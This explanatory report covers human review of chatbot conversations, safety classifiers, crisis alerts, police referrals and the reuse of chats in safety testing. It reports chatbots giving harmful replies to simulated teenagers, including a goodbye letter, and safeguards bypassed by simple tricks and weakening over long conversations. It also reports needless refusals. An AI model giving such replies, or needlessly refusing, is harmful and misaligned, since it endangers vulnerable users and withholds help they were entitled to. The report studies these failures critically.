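Four contractors who worked on Meta's chatbots told Business Insider in August 2025 that users gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), an article in *Fortune*. The contractors had found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that supply human reviewers to AI companies. They said many users wrote to the chatbot as if to a friend or a romantic partner. Some sent explicit photos, and some sent selfies, which still show a person's face after the username is removed.

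The contractors also said that personal data appeared unredacted more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley companies. This is the impression of four people, and Meta's users may write differently from other companies' users, since someone who opens Meta AI inside Instagram is already in an app for sending pictures to friends.

A Meta spokesperson told *Fortune* that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information, in line with the company's published terms. The spokesperson also said that Meta limits what personal information contractors see, instructs them on how to handle it, and treats unauthorised sharing as a breach of its policies. The more a chatbot tailors its answers to a person, the more a reviewer has to know about that person to judge the answers. The same reasoning could justify the memories summary in Project Lily.

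Human review of user recordings is older than chatbots. In 2019 newspapers reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive recordings from Siri, that Amazon had thousands of people transcribing clips from Alexa, and that Facebook was paying contractors to transcribe users' audio chats. Facebook said those users had opted in to transcription and that it had paused the work. Many of the recordings were accidental, as when an Xbox console switched itself on and Microsoft's contractors heard children talking. Messages to chatbots are usually deliberate, and they often include context that an accidental recording lacks.

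### What the companies tell users

Google gives the plainest warning, asking people on the Gemini screen not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". In February 2026, Christakis found that all five companies he compared reserved the right to have people read chats, but that only Google said so in the chat interface.

OpenAI was less forthcoming. Before publication it told Cox about the Privacy Filter, but it did not answer when he asked where it tells users that people may read their chats. After publication it pointed to a help page, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Miranda's claim that OpenAI had never explicitly said that people read chats seems too strong, since Christakis had found seven months earlier that OpenAI's documents reserved the right to have people read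 them. Tech Times UK also describes a policy that lets a limited number of authorised staff and "trusted service providers" see content to improve the models.

Few people who read that phrase would picture hundreds of contractors with a dashboard. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine it, and some of the prompts he saw support this, because their writers had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself. OpenAI's other public statements did not make the practice clearer. In November 2025, while resisting the *New York Times*'s demand for chat logs, OpenAI described conversations as among the most sensitive information in people's digital lives and set out a plan to limit human review to serious risks. The company could fairly say that this was a plan for the future, but a user who took it as a description of ChatGPT in September 2026 would have been wrong.

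Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. It says it removes account identifiers first and reviews only the conversations of users who switch the setting on, but the setting works as an opt-out.

Miranda advises ChatGPT users who don't want contractors to read their conversations to turn off the training setting. That should mostly prevent reading for quality review, but clicking a feedback button overrides the setting, and OpenAI still reads conversations for safety.

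Warning users not to share sensitive things may not be enough. Christakis cites the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, for the view that such warnings are an incomplete answer while the product keeps inviting people to share, and that they risk shifting responsibility onto users. He still wants a standard notice in every chat window. He also proposes that, where feasible, companies tell users when a conversation goes to a human reviewer or let them see a log of the kinds of access that have occurred.

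The proposal to notify users is hard to reconcile with de-identification. To tell Joanne that someone had read her chat, OpenAI would need a link between the reviewer's copy and her account, and removing that link is one of her main protections. The company could instead notify her when it copies the chat, before it removes the account details. She would then know that a person might read it, but not whether anyone had.

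Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were and let outside companies review those conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. "Millions" is the plaintiffs' word, and OpenAI has not published a count. Constantin argues that in Europe the duty to inform users doesn't depend on whether a reviewer could work out who wrote a prompt, because the EU's highest court has judged that duty from the position of the company that collects the data.

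### The people who do the reading

Users are unlikely to find out who the reviewers are. Christakis concludes that companies say too little about which vendors can see conversations and under what safeguards. The Meta contractors came through Alignerr and Outlier. For Project Lily, the class action refers only to third-party companies. Constantin mentions a contractor in North America while making a legal point, which is weak evidence of where other reviewers work.

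OpenAI says that access is subject to confidentiality requirements, and Meta points to its data policies. The reviewers' contracts would specify those requirements, such as whether a reviewer may work from home with other people in the room, and the penalty for copying a chat. Cox saw several real users' prompts through the leak, so the rules did not keep them inside the company. He chose not to quote them, to protect his sources, and the people who wrote them came to no obvious harm. A contractor with worse motives would have had the same access. ChatGPT's users know about Project Lily only because of the leak, so stricter secrecy for reviewers would have protected OpenAI as well as Joanne.

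Project Lily pays more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK, which is good for this kind of work. One reviewer called the job "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. If the guidance on emojis changes in the middle of a batch, two identical replies can get different scores, and the users whose chats were in that batch have given up some privacy for unreliable results.

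There is little evidence on how the material affects quality reviewers. The better-known case concerns workers in Kenya who labelled harmful text for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama. The entertainment site LADbible reports that some of them said commission for speed and accuracy pushed them to look at more of the text. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. Sama said it had offered counselling, and it ended the work in 2022, earlier than planned.

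Project Lily's reviewers are paid more than the Kenyan workers were and read ordinary conversations, so they probably see far less disturbing material. They also get less warning, since a message like Joanne's can appear among requests for recipes and cover letters. OpenAI's position in the Kenyan case was that Sama, as the employer, was responsible for the workers' pay and mental-health care. The reviewers who now read chats for OpenAI and Meta are also outside contractors, so the companies would probably say the same about them.

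## How signs of suicide or violence are detected and passed on

OpenAI's safety system runs while people chat and can link what it finds to an account, whereas the quality reviewers cannot contact Joanne. Software checks the conversation first. If it finds something worrying, ChatGPT may reply differently, and a trained reviewer may read the conversation. OpenAI may then write to a parent or a friend, close the account or call the police.

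OpenAI's response depends largely on who is in danger. It reports people to the police when it believes they may be about to hurt somebody else. When users seem to be a danger to themselves, it relies on ChatGPT's reply and, if they have set this up, a message to someone close to them.

### How software flags a conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists tools for detecting danger, including blocklists, hash-matching (which compares files with known harmful ones), classifiers, and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering). A blocklist would miss Joanne's message because every word in it is ordinary, but a classifier might pick it up, depending on the threshold OpenAI has chosen. If her message scored 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would trigger a response at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

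A company can use several thresholds, such as a low one for adding a helpline number to the reply and a much higher one for sending the conversation to a person. OpenAI does not publish its thresholds, but it acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some were wrong and that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

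Joanne's message "Some nights I think they'd all be better off without me" is hard to score on its own. She may be exhausted and guilty, or she may be thinking about killing herself, and her next few messages would probably show which. OpenAI says that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations, and that it has made ChatGPT better at recognising them. This requires the system to process more of what she has written, so a remark from March could affect how it treats one from May.

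Anthropic and Google also check their users' chats for safety.

### How many people are at risk, and how many flags are wrong

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

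OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent, this time counting implicit signs as well as explicit ones. Joanne's sentence would probably count, but she would probably not be among the 1.2 million, because she mentions no plan. The 1.2 million figure therefore leaves out many people who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

When something is this rare, even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Take one million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk. Assume that a classifier catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags 1,350 of the 1,500, and also 9,985 of the other 998,500. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%:

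(0.0015 × 0.90) ÷ (0.0015 × 0.90 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.12

OpenAI has not published its classifiers' accuracy, so the 90% and the 1% are assumptions. The company does say that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations, and it compares this to testing for a rare disease.

OpenAI could make the classifier stricter or have people check its flags. The table adds both options, again using assumed rates. The stricter classifier catches 60% of people at risk and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. The reviewers check the original classifier's flags and confirm 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

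| Per million users | At risk and passed on | Not at risk but passed on | Share correct | At risk but missed | Users whose chats a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 | 0 |
| Strict classifier alone | 900 | 499 | 64% | 600 | 0 |
| Original classifier, then reviewers | 1,080 | 499 | 68% | 420 | 11,335 |

On these numbers, reviewers find 180 more people at risk than the strict classifier does, with the same number of mistaken alerts. To do so, they read the chats of 9,985 people who were in no danger, some of whom will have been writing a novel or grieving for a friend.

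With 800 million users, the original classifier would flag about 9 million people a week. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI says small teams review threats of violence and suicide alerts, so they can see only a small fraction of the conversations a sensitive classifier would flag. Even so, they may have too much to review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

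The 0.15% figure has the same weakness. If OpenAI's measurement wrongly counted one user in 2,000, about a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The measurement will also have missed some people, so the true number could be higher or lower. OpenAI called the figure an initial estimate that might change substantially as its definitions and methods improved.

### What changes in ChatGPT's reply

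The first response happens inside the chat, without needing a human reader. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with sympathy. As of August 2025, ChatGPT was meant to suggest professional help and a helpline when someone expressed suicidal intent: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and the directory findahelpline.com in most other places. Classifiers also check the model's replies and block those that go against its safety training, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users. By October 2025, OpenAI was also switching sensitive conversations to models it considered safer.

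Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. For Joanne, the greater risk is a reply that gives her the number and ignores her question. Her question is relevant to suicide risk, because doctors ask patients who have just started an antidepressant to report new or worsening suicidal thoughts. A good reply would tell her that some people feel more anxious in the first weeks, ask directly whether she is thinking of suicide, and urge her to call her doctor.

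In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that these safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. This matters for intimate use because people who confide in a chatbot often talk to it for a long time.

Two months later, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time in automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. In long conversations picked because they were likely to go wrong, the figure was above 95%. OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the hard cases, so these percentages do not measure how often ordinary users get a bad reply. The standard is also open to dispute, since clinicians who rated the same replies on sensitive subjects agreed with one another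 only 71% to 77% of the time.

An outside test in 2026, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, was less favourable. It comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from test accounts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in August. The assessment reports that after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the supposed teenager to outside help in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have.

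OpenAI responded that, according to its own, larger data, it displayed helplines to under-18s more often during the period, Fried (2026) reports in the Axios article *Not safe for kids*. This doesn't contradict the institute's result, because helplines can appear more often when more teenagers bring up suicide, and the total doesn't show how many teenagers needed a helpline and never saw one. The institute's figure depends on its testers' judgment of when a referral was needed.

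### Telling a person the user has chosen

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults ask OpenAI to alert somebody they know. The user names one other adult in the settings, and ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role. The feature starts only if the person accepts within a week. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

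Suppose Joanne has named her sister as the person to contact, and she writes something much more explicit than before. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells Joanne that OpenAI may notify her sister, and suggests ways to raise it with her sister herself. A small, specially trained team then reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers also think the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends her sister a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app.

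The sample message in OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* would tell the sister that Joanne had discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and encourage her to contact Joanne. It warns that OpenAI's systems may have misread the conversation. It includes no transcript or details of the chat, so the sister would not learn about the sertraline or the arguments with Darren.

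The help page also says that OpenAI will not send a conversation for human review unless ChatGPT has first warned the user. Joanne would know that a stranger might soon read her messages, whereas Project Lily's quality reviewers never warn anyone. But the rule applies only to Trusted Contact, so a contractor could still read the same chat to grade ChatGPT's style, or a safety reviewer could read it because of a threat to somebody else.

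The warning gives her time to phone her sister before OpenAI's message arrives, or to close the app. She can also remove her contact at any time, which may stop the message. Someone who has seen the warning once may avoid the subject next time. OpenAI has published nothing on how often any of this happens.

Many married people would choose their husband or wife to receive the alert. If Joanne had named Darren, it would tell him something much more serious than what she has been hiding. OpenAI advises users to choose someone they can be honest with and to talk to that person first. A spouse may be the wrong choice for someone who is afraid of somebody at home.

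Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, so Joanne could not use it on a ChatGPT account provided by her school. It also helps only people who set it up before a crisis. If an adult has not done so, it alerts no one, however explicit their messages. For them, OpenAI's published account of its response to suicidal messages describes no step beyond the reply in the chat.

### Alerts to parents

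In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's. Parents cannot read the conversations. If OpenAI's software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI sends the parent an email, text or phone notification containing only what it thinks they need to support the teenager. When it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, the company said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. Since July, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

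The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the distress alerts often failed to arrive. Its testers set up more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents and wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, in some cases for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that had been discussing such subjects for weeks, and the institute concluded that the system seems to respond to accumulated history and not to how serious a message is. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the failure look worse than it was, because one conversation can contain many prompts and should produce one alert at most.

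OpenAI said that much of this testing took place before the parent and teenager accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Its explanation and the institute's both fit the results, because the accounts with weeks of history had also had weeks to finish linking. A tester could check which is right by linking a new account, waiting two days and then sending one very serious message. If an alert arrived, OpenAI would be right about the new accounts. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts in the evening because they are worried about that night would be relying on a system that isn't working yet, and ChatGPT should tell them so.

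In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, published tests of ChatGPT using simulated children. ChatGPT gave harmful answers 41% of the time, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around its safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In one case ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a supposed 13-year-old. In almost all the cases where the group thought parents should have been alerted, they were not.

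The article is based on the group's own release and includes no reply from OpenAI. Slow account linking might explain some of the missing alerts but not the goodbye letter, because ChatGPT's reply doesn't depend on whether a parent has linked an account. The 41% is a share of answers to prompts the group designed to test the safeguards, so it doesn't show how often real children get such replies.

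### Account bans and the Tumbler Ridge case

At OpenAI, human reviewers handle threats to other people. They look at the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation or ban the user. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. In October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat by itself if the user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that it might pause the account if this happened several times.

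OpenAI closed one such account in June 2025. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian minister responsible for AI that the company's software had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, they banned it but did not refer it to the police because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required.

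The letter does not mention a disagreement inside the company. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it. The user then opened a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the authorities had released the user's name, and then passed it to the police.

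In this case the classifier and the first stage of human review both worked. OpenAI's failure was in deciding how certain it had to be before telling anyone. The ban also made the danger harder to see, because it ended the conversations that had been flagged without alerting anyone who could have stepped in.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months before the letter. The company can now see a risk of imminent violence even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it now. The letter does not mention re-examining accounts banned under the old criteria, a step that might have identified this one before the attack.

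To judge whether looser criteria for police referrals would have been better, OpenAI would need to know how many users besides the attacker wrote similar things in June 2025 and then hurt no one. If there were 500, the looser criteria would have sent the police to 500 other people to reach one attacker. If there were five, nearly everyone would think the referrals worthwhile. OpenAI has not published a figure that would show which number is closer.

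O'Leary also promised Canada that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at spotting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI said in a post on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September, so OpenAI referred roughly one user in five million. Suicidal users are far more likely to be shown a helpline number than violent users are to be contacted by the police.

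OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals work. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter, and he cannot be one of the 200. The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida.

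The farmer's lawyer says that the farmer is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI did leave out the replies, the objection is strong, because they could show whether he was writing fiction, whether the chatbot had asked the questions he was answering, and whether it had encouraged him.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has not committed to publishing error rates, the number of bans or the number of referrals by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether many of the 200 referrals were mistakes or whether OpenAI should have made far more.

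Police can also ask OpenAI for a user's data, under different rules. Under its policy for government requests, which took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving US authorities the content of chats. It also promises to tell the user first, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. OpenAI's April 2026 account of how it refers people to the police includes no promise to tell the people it refers.

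Between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for content, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. So OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative more often in three months than governments requested chat content in six.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", citing how private conversations with ChatGPT are. That still seems to be its practice. The April 2026 post describes police referrals only where other people are in danger, and for users in distress it mentions helplines, parents and contacts the user has chosen. But the post does not repeat the 2025 statement, which described OpenAI's practice at the time and did not promise to keep it.

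Police can still obtain a suicidal user's chats by requesting them. OpenAI's policy allows it to release data without a warrant when it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury to "a person", which would include the user. If a user went missing and someone called the police, for example, the police could send OpenAI an emergency request for the user's recent conversations. OpenAI would decide whether to grant it, and might tell the user only after releasing the data.

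## How real conversations become safety tests and training examples

The software that flags Joanne's message and the model that answers her both learned from examples. For each one, somebody decided whether the message signaled danger or whether the reply was good. Companies write some examples themselves, generate others with a model, and take the rest from users. A chat that the safety system flags tonight could become a test question or a training example next year.

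### How OpenAI tests replies to people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI described how it had retrained GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better when users show signs of psychosis or mania, talk about suicide or self-harm, or seem to rely on the chatbot in place of other people. OpenAI defines the problem, measures it using test questions, user research and real conversations, and has outside clinicians check the definitions. It then retrains the model and measures again.

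For each subject, the company writes a guide, which it calls a taxonomy, that describes such conversations and the replies it wants. The guide might list Joanne's "they'd all be better off without me" as an indirect sign of suicidal thinking, and classify a reply that only explained the drug as bad. If the model gave such a reply, a clinician could write a better one for OpenAI to use in training. Retesting the model with Joanne's message would then show little, because it might have learned only that one answer, so the next test needs other people's messages.

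More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated what the models produced. To measure the change, OpenAI then had clinicians compare more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and earlier models, used language models to grade replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject, and estimated how often ChatGPT gave bad replies in ordinary use.

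| Subject | Fall in bad replies since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Good replies, graded by software: August GPT-5, then October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in bad replies in ordinary use since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 27%, then 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77%, then 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50%, then 97% | about 80% |

The columns have different starting points, so they aren't directly comparable, but in every row the clinicians found the smallest improvement. For psychosis and mania, the software's figures work out to a drop of almost 90% in bad replies.

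The choice of test cases may explain part of the difference. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. If two models each failed on 10% of messages, but their failures were unrelated, a test containing only the first model's failures would score the first about 0% and the second about 90%, even though they are equally good. The October model is a retrained version of the August one, so their failures surely overlap more. Still, a test made of old failures is poorly suited to detecting new ones caused by retraining.

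The clinicians' agreement rate of 71% to 77% also overstates their consensus, because two people guessing would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. OpenAI published only the raw agreement figures, not the share of replies the clinicians called bad, which is needed to calculate κ. At 74% agreement, κ would be 0.48 (moderate) if they called half the replies bad, but only about 0.19 (slight) if they called a fifth of them bad.

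A model can score 97% on a subject that divides clinicians because OpenAI settled the disputed questions in its guide. One psychiatrist might want the chatbot to ask Joanne about suicide immediately, while another might worry that the question would make her close the app. The example is labeled according to whichever view OpenAI adopted.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for a $5 million research grant programme, tells researchers to check software graders against human experts and publish the rate of agreement. It also warns against letting a model grade itself or related models. OpenAI disclosed that language models graded its tests but did not name the models.

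### Messages that people write

A red-team dataset is a collection of prompts or conversations that testers use to check whether a model responds harmfully. Staff and hired testers write many of these, often by playing a difficult or vulnerable user. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the company's staff and outsiders tested early versions of the voice models released in July 2026 on self-harm, emotional reliance and other subjects. The card does not include their prompts or the number of testers.

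Academics and campaign groups publish their own test sets, which are usually short. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on several OpenAI models and on Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. On a set of blunt requests for help with self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, every model responded safely at least 99.9% of the time, so that set can no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

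Another set has 30 questions about suicide that clinicians ranked by risk. The GPT-5 models always directly answered the least risky questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. The researchers consider Ash's directness better matched to risk, but refusing to give a statistic doesn't protect anyone. A chatbot can do well on a test that counts only dangerous answers by being unhelpful, so Anthropic also advises researchers to count needless refusals.

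### Messages that a model writes

A model can write thousands of test messages in an afternoon without exposing anyone's private information. OpenAI generated some of its voice tests from its own safety policies and converted the text to speech, which let it cover situations too rare to find easily in users' chats. Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models in late 2025 with synthetic single messages about suicide and self-harm. Other developers have models play a user through a whole conversation. *MindEval* (2025), for instance, has models act as patients with written profiles, and experts validated this method.

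OpenAI also used attacker models to write prompts that might get past GPT-6 Astra's refusals on subjects such as violence. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Using a separate attacker matters because a model can learn to recognise its usual attacker's style without becoming safer in general. OpenAI described no similar separation for its October 2025 distress tests.

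### Messages taken from users

OpenAI now bases its main safety tests, called Production Benchmarks, on how people use ChatGPT, because recent models had scored close to full marks on its older tests. The effect of using real conversations can be seen in the voice tests, where OpenAI tested the same models on one set of real recordings and one generated set. The table gives the share of safe replies from the old voice model and its replacement, GPT-Live-1.

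| Subject | Real recordings: old, then new | Generated messages: old, then new |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.90, then 0.90 | 0.57, then 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89, then 0.96 | 0.72, then 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88, then 0.82 | 0.72, then 0.91 |

Scores for emotional reliance improved greatly on the generated messages but fell slightly on the real recordings, though the decline was not statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing. A message generated from a policy on dependence probably makes the dependence obvious. If OpenAI had used only the generated test, it would have reported clear progress on a problem where its users may have seen none.

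Anthropic's tests show a similar gap. On synthetic single messages with a clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and the newer Opus 4.5 98.6%. Anthropic then took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had sent through the feedback button, and had each model continue them from the middle. Opus 4.5 responded well 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 only 36%. The use of real conversations isn't the only reason for the larger gap. In some of them, an older Claude model had already responded badly, and the model being tested had to change course. This test depends on users reporting conversations in which the chatbot let them down.

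OpenAI took its voice recordings from users who had chosen to share them, checked whether they had since opted out or deleted anything, and removed identifying details. OpenAI doesn't mention these steps in its description of the GPT-6 Astra benchmarks. It calls the conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data", which could mean users' own words or imitations of them. The tests for under-18s also use "production-derived" examples, so teenagers may have written some of them.

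These chats are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, a company picking messages at random would have to read about 2 million to collect 1,000. In practice it needs software to find them, and the test then leaves out whatever the software misses. If Joanne's message scored just below the threshold, it would probably never become a test question for the system that missed it.

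### Whether a training opt-out covers safety work

Opting out does not keep flagged chats out of training at Anthropic. Its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists a safety flag as a route into training that is separate from the user's own choice. According to the privacy policy text in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, Anthropic will use flagged chats despite an opt-out to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research".

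To train a classifier on a flagged chat, developers attach the correct label to a message and penalise the classifier by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that label. If Joanne's message scored 0.4 and a reviewer decided the risk was real, the penalty would be about 0.92. Raising the score to 0.7 would cut it to about 0.36.

Developers need false alarms as much as correct ones, because a classifier learns what not to flag from examples like a crime novelist's chapter. The exception for flagged chats therefore also covers people whose chats were flagged by mistake, and because real danger is so rare, they could easily be the majority.

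There is a reasonable case for using the exception to train the classifier. Without it, somebody planning to hurt another person could opt out to keep the classifier from learning from them, and a classifier trained only on volunteers might work worse for people who value their privacy. The case is much weaker for "AI safety research", which could cover much of what an AI company does. Users also can't object if they don't know that software has flagged them.

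### Public collections of real chats

Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on chats that people agreed to make public. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked users to opt in to the collection of their transcripts and request headers, the technical details a browser sends with each message. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models, collected from 210,000 internet addresses between April and August 2023. LMSYS, the group that ran the website, obtained consent through the site's "Terms of use" section. This is weaker consent, because visitors came to try out chatbots and many people skip terms of use.

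LMSYS made what it called its best efforts to remove every conversation containing personally identifiable information, but such efforts tend to fall short. In WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifiable details about users and about other people, who had not consented, and told the maintainers before publishing. A third collection, ShareGPT, was withdrawn after social security numbers and other personal details turned up in it, according to Tran and colleagues.

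A search for obvious identifiers appears to miss much of the personal information in chat logs. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model labelled 1.24 million user messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them, but only 1.5% stated an age and 0.3% a gender.

These collections have become standard research material. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* describes using its conversations to develop models that detect harmful content. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study summaries of how people use Claude, and had them test their questions on WildChat before it ran them on Claude users' data. This spared Claude users some exposure, but the WildChat conversations remain public. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also names WildChat among the resources someone might use to re-identify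 people in the published summaries.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The best-known dispute over reusing crisis conversations predates ChatGPT and involves Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. The charity helped set up Loris.ai, a for-profit company that made software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. It owned a stake in Loris, gave the company anonymised data from the crisis conversations, and was to receive a share of its revenue. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022.

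Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details, that texters had agreed to terms disclosing the sharing, and that the income would help keep the service running. Critics, including former volunteers, answered that people thinking of suicide don't read terms of service. Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, urged the charity to stop. Crisis Text Line ended the sharing within days and asked Loris to delete the data. The technology researcher danah boyd, a board member who had supported the arrangement, said publicly that the charity had been wrong.

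People objected to Loris because messages sent to a crisis volunteer had been used to help handle customer complaints, though no texter is known to have been identified through it. Their objection fits Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity better than Tran and colleagues' survey does, since the survey's respondents rated sharing much the same whatever its purpose. People may make a distinction in a single concrete case that they don't make across 30 short scenarios.

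Using a crisis conversation to improve a chatbot's replies to people in crisis is easier to defend, because it is close to the reason the person wrote. Joanne might well want the next person to get a better answer than she did. But chatbot companies, which sell the product her words improve, rely on much the same defence as the charity did, that the data is anonymised and users accepted the terms.

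### Whether synthetic conversations can replace real ones

If models could imitate distressed users well enough, companies would not need Joanne's message. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested such imitations in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They had seven simulated users attempt the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62 of them about mental health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing a person with a background suited to the task, wrote 2,102. The simulated users generally revealed more about their relationships and plans and praised the chatbot much more, so tests that rely on them can make a chatbot look better than it is.

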